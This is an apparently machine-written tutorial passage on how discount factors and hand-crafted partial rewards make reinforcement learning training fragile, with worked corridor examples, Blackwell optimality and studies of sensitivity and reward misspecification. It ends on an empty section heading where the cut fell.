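# Discount factors and hand-crafted partial rewards in reinforcement learning, and why they make training fragile

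## Rewards, returns and what fragility means here

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Nobody tells it which action was correct, unlike in training on labelled examples. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play Atari games and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models on reasoning problems.

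The designer has to supply the rewards and a rule for adding them up, which usually means picking numbers by hand for the discount factor and the partial rewards. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Partial rewards are given for apparent progress, before the agent has finished the task. Either choice can determine whether training succeeds, and values that work in one setting often fail in another.

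### A robot in a corridor

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. For example, a robot might start in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor, with a goal in cell 5. The states are the five cells, and the actions are moving left and moving right. Moving left from cell 1 hits the wall and leaves the robot where it was. The transitions give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. On a floor with good grip, every move succeeds. On a slippery floor, moving right from cell 2 might reach cell 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the robot in cell 2. The reward is 1 for entering cell 5 and 0 for any other move. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always move right" or "toss a coin".

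The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on. Without discounting it is the plain total, so a robot that walks straight from cell 1 to the goal on a good floor collects 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 1. The discounted return shrinks each reward according to how far off it is:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The next reward counts in full, and each later reward counts γ times as much as the one before it. With γ at 0.9, the same walk has a return of 0.9³, or 0.729.

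The agent aims for a high return, which can mean giving up reward now. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that relays signals to users on the ground. Hovering over a dense crowd brings a high immediate reward, but the battery is low. Flying to the charging station gives up some of that reward but lets the drone continue its mission.

The corridor is an episodic task because it ends when the robot reaches the goal, and the next attempt starts afresh. Continuing tasks, such as cooling a data centre, have no natural end, so the undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit. With any γ below 1, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. This quantity, called the effective horizon, is roughly how many steps ahead still matter.

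### Values, and learning them from other values

A value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. For the robot that always moves right, with γ at 0.9 and a good floor, cell 4 has a value of 1, cell 3 a value of 0.9, cell 2 a value of 0.81 and cell 1 a value of 0.729. Each of these is 0.9 times its neighbour's, and that regularity is an instance of the Bellman equation:

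V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, r the next reward, s′ the next state, and E the average over the policy's possible actions and the possible transitions. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many algorithms use the value of a state and action together, Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. For the best possible policy, the equation takes the maximum over actions instead of using the policy's choice.

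An agent does not start out knowing these values, so it has to estimate them. It can wait until each episode ends and average the returns, or it can bootstrap, which means updating one value estimate from another. A bootstrapping agent shifts V(s) some fraction of the way towards r + γV(s′) after each move, using its current estimate of V(s′). If all the estimates start at zero and the fraction, or step size, is one half, the first successful walk changes only cell 4, to 0.5. On the second walk, cell 3 rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, and cell 4 rises to 0.75. The reward's effect reaches one cell further back with each walk. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* that bootstrapping lets an agent learn from unfinished episodes and avoids much of the random variation in complete returns, but errors in the estimates bias whatever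 the agent builds on them. An error in cell 4's estimate spreads to cell 3 through the same update, and is multiplied by γ at every step.

Much of the research on robot control uses algorithms with two learned parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function used to evaluate the actor's moves. The difference r + γV(s′) − V(s) estimates the *advantage* of a move. With the estimates above, moving right from cell 3 has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45, while moving left has an advantage of −0.225 because the estimate for cell 2 is still zero. Training then makes moving right more likely and moving left less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a very widely used algorithm, works this way with two neural networks. The discount factor therefore affects both the critic's estimates and the signal that trains the actor.

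### Why designers add partial rewards

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. This hardly matters with five cells, because a robot that chooses left or right by coin toss reaches the goal after 20 moves on average. With 100 cells, the average rises to 9,900 moves, while the direct walk takes 99. A wrong move here sets the robot back only one cell. If every move left sent it back to the start, it would need about two million coin-toss moves on average to reach a goal just 20 moves away. Until the robot first reaches the goal, every reward is zero, so it can't learn that right is better than left. Wen and colleagues make the general point that random early policies seldom find any reward, so the data stay poor, and so do the policies trained on them.

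Designers usually deal with sparse rewards by adding partial rewards. They might give the robot 0.1 for each move to the right, so that it gets feedback from the first few steps. Partial rewards are nearly unavoidable in robotics, where a reward only for completing the task is often too sparse for efficient learning. But they also change the sum that the agent maximises. A robot that shuffles between cells 1 and 2 collects 0.1 on every second move for as long as the episode lasts. One special form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but most hand-crafted partial rewards have no such proof.

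### The reward and the task metric

The designer of the corridor wants the robot to reach the goal, and rewards it for moving right only as a means to that end. The reward is what the agent receives in training, while the task metric is the measure the designer cares about, such as the success rate or the undiscounted score in a game. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of methods that use language models to write reward functions, gives the example of a robot arm that has to lift a cube and hold it at a set height for two seconds. The reward is the sum of three terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and keeping it up. The metric is the share of attempts that end in a full two-second hold.

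The distinction goes back to a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, who called the designer's measure *fitness*. They defined a good reward as one that leads a particular learning procedure, in a particular environment, to a policy with high fitness. They trained simulated agents under a grid of candidate rewards, each assigning numbers to conditions such as hunger and thirst, and kept the reward whose agent gathered the most fitness over its lifetime. They argued that this reward need not be the fitness measure itself, because an agent with limited time and information may achieve higher fitness when rewarded for something else. This is the strongest argument for partial rewards, but it also shows their weakness, because the quality of a reward depends on the learner and the environment as well as on the task.

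Choosing the metric takes judgement too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that a metric ranks all possible policies, and that different metrics typically produce different rankings and different top policies. A published metric also doesn't always match what people see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors watched trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings followed the benchmark scores closely on a set of table-top manipulation tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but only loosely on tasks with a humanoid robot (0.26). The study was small, with only two raters, and the authors note that some relevant factors, such as forward speed in a bad gait, are hard to judge from video.

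### Three kinds of fragility

People call reinforcement learning fragile, or brittle, for several reasons, and three of them bear on discounting and partial rewards.

**Sensitivity** means that a small change in a setting changes the learned policy. Researchers usually look for it with a sensitivity curve, which plots performance against one setting while everything else stays fixed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that if performance drops suddenly outside a narrow range, the algorithm will probably be hard to tune in a new environment, even if its best result is good. Changing γ changes the returns, which may change which policy is best. It also changes every bootstrapped update, so it may affect whether training finds the best policy.

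**Poor transfer** means that a setting that works well for one task, dataset or algorithm fails on another. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) proposes a way to measure it. The method first rescales the scores so that different tasks are comparable. It then takes the average score with settings tuned separately for each task and subtracts the best average that any single fixed setting achieves. If one setting scores 1.0 and 0.2 on two tasks, another scores 0.3 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.7 on both, separate tuning averages 0.95 and the best fixed setting averages 0.7. Using one setting for both tasks therefore lowers the average score by 0.25.

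Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and several variants in five simulated walking and swimming tasks. They tried 625 combinations of four settings with 200 runs of each, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. One combination came near the top on Halfcheetah, a two-legged runner, but did badly on Swimmer. Another was in the top quarter on both, so a decent compromise existed for that pair. The variants rescale observations, values or advantages, and some were thought to make PPO easier to tune. No variant both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. Every variant that rescaled the advantages raised both. Adkins and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find this much sensitivity among such similar tasks. They did not vary γ, so their results are evidence about the fragility of the rest of the algorithm but not about discounting itself.

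Other work finds the same thing with other algorithms. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for a good step size for DQN, an algorithm that estimates action values with a neural network, and found none that worked consistently in even a majority of its environments. The most influential setting can also vary. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that the step size had the most influence for every algorithm tested on Atari games. Results in continuous control were more mixed. For one algorithm, ACT, the step size mattered most overall, but on several tasks the number of actions the policy plans at a time mattered more, so tuning only the usual settings can miss the most important one.

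Reward functions transfer badly too. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes "reward overfitting", in which designers who judge a reward by training on it end up tailoring it to one algorithm or one configuration of the environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) traces a related failure to how people write rewards. A designer checks that the reward leads to good behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind, but the same reward may not do so on a new kind of terrain. Advice about how to design rewards seems to transfer little better. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 choices in the design procedure across nine tasks and up to three methods, and only four clearly helped. The choices included how much feedback to give the language model that writes the reward.

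**Divergence** means that the agent earns high reward but does badly on the task metric, or on what the metric was intended to capture. The same benchmark study found this in the rewards supplied with the humanoid's walking and crawling tasks. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two simple control scripts by hand, with no learning involved. These earned comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place, so the fault lay in the reward. In an assistive task from the same study, a simulated robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

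Discounting can create a similar gap even when nothing is wrong with the rewards. Designers commonly report a success rate or an undiscounted score, while the agent trains on a discounted return. A robot that reaches the end of the corridor counts as a success whether it takes 4 moves or 40, but with γ at 0.9, its return is 0.729 in the first case and 0.016 in the second.

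## What the discount factor makes an agent prefer

Suppose an agent can end its task now for a reward of 1, or continue for 49 more steps and end it with a reward of 10. The later reward is worth 10γ⁴⁹ now, so waiting is better when γ is above about 0.954. With γ at 0.95, the later reward is worth 0.81 and the best policy ends the task now. With γ at 0.96, it is worth 1.35 and the best policy waits. If the designer cares about the undiscounted score, raising γ by 0.01 increases the best policy's score from 1 to 10.

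A perfect learner would behave in the same way, so this is not a failure of training. The value of each option changes smoothly with γ, but the best policy changes abruptly where the two values cross. Near that point the values are close, so a small error in estimating them can reverse the choice. At γ = 0.955, for example, waiting is worth 1.05, and an estimate that is 5% too low is enough to reverse it.

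In general, an agent waits k steps for a reward R times as large only if γ exceeds a threshold of R^(−1/k). If the later reward were 2 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 0.954 to 0.986. If the designer kept the 10 but ran the controller ten times as fast, the same wait would take 490 steps and the threshold would be 0.995. With a γ of 0.99, the agent waits in the first two cases but not in the third, even though the rewards and the delay in seconds are the same in the third case as in the first.

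### What γ can stand for

Whether the discount factor should be 0.95 or 0.96 depends on what it represents. It can represent a real preference for early rewards, the chance that the task continues, or nothing about the task.

Economists use discounting to describe time preference, and usually trace the model to Paul Samuelson's 1937 paper "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, agrees but points out that Samuelson was mainly trying to measure utility and dealt with choice over time only indirectly. When the rewards are money, the interest rate determines γ. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the interest rate per step as (1−γ)/γ. At 5% per step, γ is 1/1.05, or 0.952, and the agent should take the 1, because 1 invested at 5%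 grows to 10.9 over 49 steps. The task therefore fixes γ here, but only together with the length of a step. An agent that decides daily and faces 5% a year needs a γ of about 0.99987.

Discounting can also stand for the risk that the task ends early. Suppose that after every step there is a chance of 1−γ that everything stops, whatever the agent does. The agent collects the next reward for certain, the one after it with probability γ, the one after that with probability γ², and so on. The expected plain sum of rewards is then

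E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

which is exactly the expected discounted return of a task that never stops. With a 5% chance of stopping after each step, the agent has only an 8.1% chance of lasting long enough to collect the 10. Taking the 1 is then the better choice on the undiscounted score as well.

Here too the task determines γ, and a designer could estimate it from records of how long runs last. But the equivalence holds only if the chance of stopping is constant and does not depend on the agent's behaviour. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a single γ may describe the risk poorly when stopping depends on the state or the action, as with a robot that is more likely to break down at high speed. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) adds that choosing one γ amounts to assuming the designer already knows the stopping rate.

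In many reinforcement learning tasks, neither meaning applies. In Tetris, a row cleared late in the game counts as much as one cleared early, so the natural discount factor is 1, as Petrik and Scherrer (2008) observe in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*. They write that the discount factor often has no meaning in reinforcement learning problems, and that people use it for its mathematical convenience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two conveniences. Discounting keeps the return finite, so policies that would all earn an infinite total can be compared. It also makes the Bellman update a contraction, meaning that each update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of value estimates to at most γ times its former size. Repeated updates therefore converge on a single answer from any starting point.

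Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting, and treat γ as part of the solution method instead of part of the problem. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 thesis, notes that practitioners often discount episodic tasks too, although the sum of rewards over a finite episode is finite without discounting. When discounting is artificial, the task does not determine whether γ should be 0.95 or 0.96, but the choice can reverse the agent's behaviour.

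### How far ahead the agent looks

The stopping-chance reading shows where the formula for the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), comes from. The average number of rewards an agent collects before the task stops is the sum of its chances of collecting each one:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

In the sum S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, everything after the first term equals γS, so S = 1 + γS and S = 1/(1−γ). A γ of 0.95 gives 20 rewards on average. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017), a study of decision-making under uncertainty, gives a mean lifetime of 19 periods for the same factor because it does not count the first period.

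The effective horizon is an average, so rewards beyond it still count. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, the 100 steps within the horizon carry about 63% of the total weight, and later steps carry the other 37%. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the fewest steps that carry all but a small share ε of the weight, with ε chosen by the designer. With ε = 5% and γ = 0.99, this horizon is 299 steps, about three times the usual figure.

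Larger rewards can also affect an agent's choices from further away. In the opening example, the later reward is ten times as large, so the agent becomes willing to wait 49 steps for it once its effective horizon reaches about 22 steps. A designer who knows that success takes 49 steps can't conclude that γ must be at least 0.98, or that 0.98 is enough, because the γ required also depends on what else the agent could do in the meantime.

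### Blackwell optimality

For a designer who uses γ only as a device, one natural standard is a policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1. The statistician David Blackwell introduced this standard in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold below 1 up to 1. In the opening example, waiting is Blackwell optimal, and the threshold is 0.954.

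Blackwell proved that every task with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations whose solution gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Since only finitely many policies pick one definite action in each state, there is a value of γ below 1 above which the ranking of the best policies no longer changes.

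At discount factors below the last crossing, the best policy can change many times. In 1966 Smallwood showed that the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example in which the same policy is optimal in separate intervals. Option A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Option B gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, so its value is 6γ − 8γ². A is better when γ is below 1/4 or above 1/2, and B is better in between.

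| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Better option | Its undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | A | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.12 | B | −2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | A | 1 |

At γ = 0.2, the agent gives little weight to later rewards and takes the 1. At 0.4, it gives the 6 enough weight to choose B, but gives too little to the −8 that follows. B has the higher discounted return when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and A does otherwise. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore gives later rewards more weight but lowers the agent's undiscounted return. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the better of two policies can alternate in this way over any number of intervals, with any choice of switching points. A designer who tries a few values of γ and sees performance fall as γ rises can't safely conclude that still higher values will be worse.

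The Blackwell discount factor is the threshold above which every discount factor below 1 gives the same optimal policies, all Blackwell optimal. It can be higher than the discount factor from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik add an option C to their example, whose value is 1 at γ = 0.75 and lower everywhere else. A is optimal from 0.5 upwards, but C ties with it at 0.75 and a solver might return C instead, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75. Earlier authors, including Dewanto and Gallagher, used the term for the lower threshold. The difference matters only at isolated values of γ where policies tie.

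### Why designers rarely know the threshold

A designer who knew the Blackwell discount factor could set γ just above it and use any standard algorithm. But that factor depends on all the rewards and transition probabilities, which are usually unknown when training starts.

Computing a Blackwell-optimal policy is not easy, even with a complete model of the environment. Grand-Clément and Petrik found only two existing algorithms for it and knew of no available implementation of either. One extends linear programming from ordinary numbers to power series and has no guarantee on its running time. The other solves a nested sequence of equations, with three linear programs at each stage.

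They proposed calculating a safe upper limit on the threshold instead. Their formula works for any finite task with rational rewards and probabilities, so it has to cover the worst case. For the five-cell corridor with a slippery floor, where moves succeed with probability 0.9, it gives a discount factor with an effective horizon of more than 10¹⁴¹ steps. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) derives a much tighter limit, which reduces the horizon for the same corridor to about 800,000 steps. Yet moving right is the best policy there for any γ above 0, because reaching the goal sooner is always better. A limit based only on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominator of the probabilities doesn't take this into account.

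Some small tasks need a very high γ. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which the agent, in the first state, can either stay for a reward of 0 or accept a reward of −1 for a one-in-ten chance of moving to the second state. From each intermediate state, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of moving on and otherwise returns to the start. The last state gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. With five states, trying to leave the first state is the better choice only if γ exceeds about 0.9999, so an agent with γ at 0.999 stays there for ever and earns nothing. Every additional state adds another 9 to the threshold.

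The threshold also varies within one family of tasks. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a long corridor in which the agent can stay at the near end for a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to the far end and collect 1 at every step from then on. Staying is better whenever ε is greater than γ^H. If ε is 0.01, walking is better only when γ exceeds 0.955 for a 100-step walk, or 0.995 for a 1,000-step walk. For any γ below 1 fixed in advance, the agent will prefer to stay if the corridor is long enough. Dewanto and Gallagher found similar variation in three families of tasks. They changed the number of states in a queueing problem and a chain, and one constant in the rewards of a third task, and the critical factor followed no simple rule.

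Even with γ above the threshold, an agent can choose the wrong policy if its value estimates are slightly off. In Denis's corridor with a 100-step walk and γ at 0.96, staying at the near end is worth 0.25 and walking from there is worth 0.42, while being at the far end is worth 25. An error of 0.2 in the estimates, less than 1% of the largest value, can therefore make the agent stay and earn 0.01 per step instead of walking to the far end and earning 1 per step there.

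### How much a low discount factor can cost

Petrik and Scherrer proved a limit on how far the optimal values under two discount factors can differ. If the lower factor is β, the higher one is γ and no reward exceeds r_max, then in every state the difference is at most

(γ − β) r_max / ((1 − β)(1 − γ))

Suppose a task has a Blackwell discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent is trained at 0.95. The limit is then 0.04/(0.05 × 0.01), or 80. Values at 0.99 can reach 100, so this limit rules out very little.

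The formula can be rearranged as r_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, which here are 100 steps and 20 steps. The proof compares a single Bellman update under each factor. Using β instead of γ changes the update by at most γ − β times the largest possible value, r_max/(1−γ). Over later updates, these errors add up to at most 1/(1−β) times that amount.

The limit applies to the difference between optimal values, each calculated with its own discount factor, which is different from the value an agent loses by using the wrong policy. In a task with one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step, the value is 100 under 0.99 and 20 under 0.95. The difference reaches the limit of 80, but the agent loses nothing because it has no choice to make. Petrik and Scherrer show that when rewards are never negative, the loss has the same limit, so a policy that is optimal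 at 0.95 falls at most 80 short of the best value when re-evaluated at 0.99.

The true loss can be far smaller than the bound. Dividing the rewards in the opening example by ten, so that none exceeds 1, gives a choice between 0.1 now and 1 after 49 more steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth 0.61, so an agent that takes the 0.1 loses 0.51, far below the 80 that the bound allows. That loss is still serious, because it is five-sixths of the available value. A designer therefore can't use the bound to determine whether a particular γ is safe. The bound also leaves out learning errors, which Petrik and Scherrer treat as a separate term, and it gives no useful limit on the loss in undiscounted total reward, because it grows to infinity as the higher factor approaches 1.

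### What happened in a gridworld

Dewanto and Gallagher tested how γ affects learning on a navigation task. The agent moves north, east, south or west on a 25-by-25 grid without obstacles, and receives +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other move. It sometimes slips and stays in place or moves in a different direction. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the start, so the task repeats indefinitely and the researchers could judge policies by their average reward per step.

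The experiment compared learning curves for a range of discount factors γ, using an agent trained with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and updates them by bootstrapping. The step size was tuned beforehand, and the initial estimates were set high to encourage exploration. When γ was below a critical value of about 0.83, the agent settled on policies with a lower average reward than the best possible. With higher values it reached the best average reward but took longer, and the delay grew with γ. Values around 0.83 gave both a good policy and fast learning.

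That is clear evidence of sensitivity, though the 0.83 may not measure preference alone, because the researchers read it from learning curves. If moves never slipped, any γ above 0 would favour the shortest route, as in the corridor. But at a low γ, a goal 40 steps away would add almost nothing to the value estimates, so good and bad moves would have nearly equal estimates. Some of the poor policies below 0.83 may therefore be due to values too small to learn from.

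In a second test, which involved no learning, Dewanto and Gallagher took three small tasks, described each policy by two adjustable numbers, and mapped the discounted value of every combination. When γ was far below the critical factor, the policy with the best average reward was only a local peak on the map, and a different policy had the highest discounted value. A stronger optimiser would not help in such a case, because it would be more likely to leave the local peak for the higher one and end up with a lower average reward.

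### Would it be enough to set γ close to 1?

In theory, every discount factor above the threshold gives the same optimal policies, so a value very close to 1 seems safe for a designer who doesn't know the threshold.

The rule is wrong when γ represents a real feature of the task. If a task has a 5% chance of stopping after each step, the correct γ is 0.95. An agent trained at 0.99 without being shown that risk would turn down a certain reward of 1 for a gamble worth 0.81 on average. When discounting is artificial, the rule moves γ in the right direction, but how close to 1 it needs to be depends on the task. A γ of 0.999 is more than enough for Denis's 1,000-step corridor but too low for the five-state lottery.

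Higher discount factors also require more computation. Each round of Bellman updates is only guaranteed to shrink the error to γ times its previous size, so cutting the error to 1% of its starting value can take 44 rounds at 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. Allamigeon and colleagues report that, when the model is known, the upper bound on the number of iterations for one standard method grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. When the agent has to learn from samples, the computation guaranteed to be enough for some methods grows with the cube of the horizon, so moving from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by about a thousand. These are worst-case guarantees, not measured training times, but the slower learning in the gridworld fits this pattern. Longer horizons also make sampled returns noisier.

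The amount of computation or data needed when γ is close to 1 depends on the method. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, with a known model, linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time even at their extreme discount factors, because its running time depends on the number of digits in γ rather than the effective horizon. Dewanto and Gallagher also mention a variant of Q-learning whose sample requirements do not grow with γ, but it works only in a particular type of environment and needs an extra setting.

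Precision also limits how high γ can usefully be. In a continuing task that gives a reward of up to 1 per step, an agent that wastes one step loses at most 1, whatever γ is. But values can reach 100 when γ is 0.99 and 10,000 when it is 0.9999, so the same loss falls from 1% of the value to 0.01%, and a value function has to be correspondingly more accurate to reveal it. Other differences shrink toward zero as γ approaches 1. If one route gives 2 immediately and another gives 1 immediately and 1 on the next step, the first is better by 1−γ, which is one millionth when γ is 0.999999. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore recommend a γ at or above the critical factor but below a practical ceiling that depends on the precision of the computation.

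A designer can set γ to exactly 1 if every episode is certain to end. A continuing task without discounting needs a different objective, such as the average reward per step.

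## Why the discount factor that suits the task may not suit learning

In many simulated robot tasks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and researchers report the undiscounted score, but the most common discount factor is 0.99. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) points out that this gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, much shorter than the episode. At the start of an episode, a reward on the last step is multiplied by about 0.00004. With γ at 0.999, it would be multiplied by 0.37, which is far closer to the full weight it has in the reported score. Yet Tang and colleagues found that 0.999 rarely works well in practice.

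A higher γ can make a good policy harder to find. An agent with limited data and an imperfect value function may therefore learn a better policy with a lower γ than the task calls for.

### How errors and noise grow

Each Bellman update shrinks existing errors in the value estimates to at most γ times their size. In practice, it also adds new errors, because the agent sees only a sample of the possible transitions and a neural network can't fit every value exactly. If each update adds an error of up to ε, the total error e can grow until each update adds as much error as it removes. At that point e = γe + ε, so e = ε/(1−γ). If ε is 0.01, the estimates can be off by 0.1 when γ is 0.9, by 1 when γ is 0.99 and by 10 when γ is 0.999.

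The loss from acting on these estimates can grow even faster. The agent may overrate the state that one action leads to by e and underrate the alternative by e, so it can lose up to 2γe in a single decision. If it loses that much at every step, the total discounted loss is 2γe/(1−γ), which equals 2γε/(1−γ)² when e = ε/(1−γ). For a fixed ε, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this worst case by 110.

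The same square appears in the theory behind TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. TRPO's guarantee of improvement subtracts a penalty for changing the policy. For a given policy change and largest advantage, this penalty is proportional to γ/(1−γ)². In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) extended the guarantee to undiscounted tasks by replacing that fraction with the square of the longest expected episode length. For episodes of 1,000 steps, this factor is about 100 times as large as with γ at 0.99.

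A higher discount factor γ also makes returns noisier. If rewards are independent, each with variance σ², the discounted return has variance σ²/(1−γ²), which is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9, 50σ² at 0.99 and 500σ² at 0.999. Suppose an action adds 0.1 to the next reward and has no later effect. Its benefit is the same at every γ, but the agent needs about ten times as many sampled returns to detect it at 0.99 as at 0.9. If rewards within an episode tend to be high or low together, the variance grows even faster with γ.

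### Tetris with a shorter horizon

Petrik and Scherrer reported in 2008 that an artificially low discount factor could significantly improve play in Tetris, even though the game's natural discount factor is 1. They used approximate dynamic programming, which applies Bellman updates to a value function too simple to represent every state exactly.

Their first explanation comes from adding two worst-case limits: the cost of the shorter horizon and the cost of learning errors. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the task calls for a γ of 0.99, and that each update adds an error of up to 0.01. The formulas above and in the previous section then give these limits on the loss:

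| γ used in training | Limit from shorter horizon | Limit from learning errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 1.8 | 91.8 |
| 0.96 | 75 | 12 | 87 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 198 | 198 |

The total is lowest when γ is near 0.96. But no policy can lose more than 100 in this task, so a limit of 198 is uninformative and one of 87 is nearly so. Petrik and Scherrer concluded that such bounds are too loose to fully justify the better play. They derived tighter bounds for tasks where rewards arrive sporadically, as in Tetris, and these support a significant gain from a lower γ.

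The result shows that a lower γ can help a weak method, but not that it makes the method good. *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, 2013) noted that algorithms based almost entirely on approximate value functions had performed poorly at Tetris, unlike methods that search directly for a policy.

### Limited data and the number of candidate policies

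A lower γ can also help when the value function is exact but the agent's model of the environment is not. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that when an agent plans with transition probabilities estimated from data, a shorter horizon can produce a better policy than the true horizon does, even when the policies are judged over the true horizon.

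Their explanation depends on how many policies the data could lead the agent to choose. Suppose that in each of ten states, the agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or forgo it and receive at most 1 per step from the next step on. Continuing is worth at most γ/(1−γ), which is less than 1 when γ is below 0.5. The agent then stops in all ten states, whatever transition probabilities it has estimated. At a higher γ, the choice in each state can depend on those estimates, and up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different policies could look best. With so many candidates and little data, one is likely to look good by chance.

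Jiang and colleagues proved that the number of candidate policies rises with γ, and used this result to bound the loss from planning with an estimated model. A low γ excludes many bad policies that fit the data by chance, but may also exclude the best policy. With more data, chance fits become rarer and the best planning horizon moves closer to the true one.

How much performance a short horizon loses also depends on the structure of the task. In a follow-up study, *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari assumed an accurate model and identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found support for shorter horizons, particularly when the agent can't observe the full state. A γ tuned in a simulator that reveals the full state may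 therefore be too high for a robot with limited sensors, even if the task is otherwise identical.

### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

Regularisation is the general name for techniques that stop a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, often by penalising large parameters. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that lowering γ is equivalent to adding a particular penalty to some common bootstrapping algorithms. If the task calls for a discount factor γₑ and the agent uses a lower γ, the difference that drives its update can be rearranged as

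r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)V(s)]

The first three terms in the brackets form an ordinary update with the higher discount factor and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate for the current state towards zero, as a penalty proportional to V(s)² would. The fraction outside the brackets only reduces the step size. With γₑ at 0.99, the pull is 4% of the current estimate when γ is 0.95 and 24% when γ is 0.8.

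Amit and colleagues tested the effect of lowering γ on 1,000 randomly generated 4-by-4 grids. With little data, a lower γ made the value estimates significantly more accurate, and an ordinary penalty on the parameters helped about as much. They then trained simulated robots with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, on 200,000 steps of experience or fewer, and measured the undiscounted score. Values of γ around 0.99 were best with 200,000 steps, but lower values generally did better with less experience, such as 0.8 on Ant, a four-legged robot.

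The best γ can therefore change with the size of the dataset even when the task, algorithm and metric stay the same. Results also varied widely between robots, and Amit and colleagues recommended tuning γ separately for each environment and amount of data. A designer who tunes γ in short trial runs to save computation may pick a value that is too low for the full run.

Some environments mix slowly, meaning that the agent's starting point affects where it is for a long time. In the grid experiments, a lower γ improved the value estimates most in these environments, because a few trajectories cover them poorly. But Amit and colleagues also cite a 2001 result by Sham Kakade that a lower γ distorts the objective less when mixing is fast. A lower γ may therefore harm the policy most in the same environments where the estimates most need regularising.

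### Why uneven data make it fail

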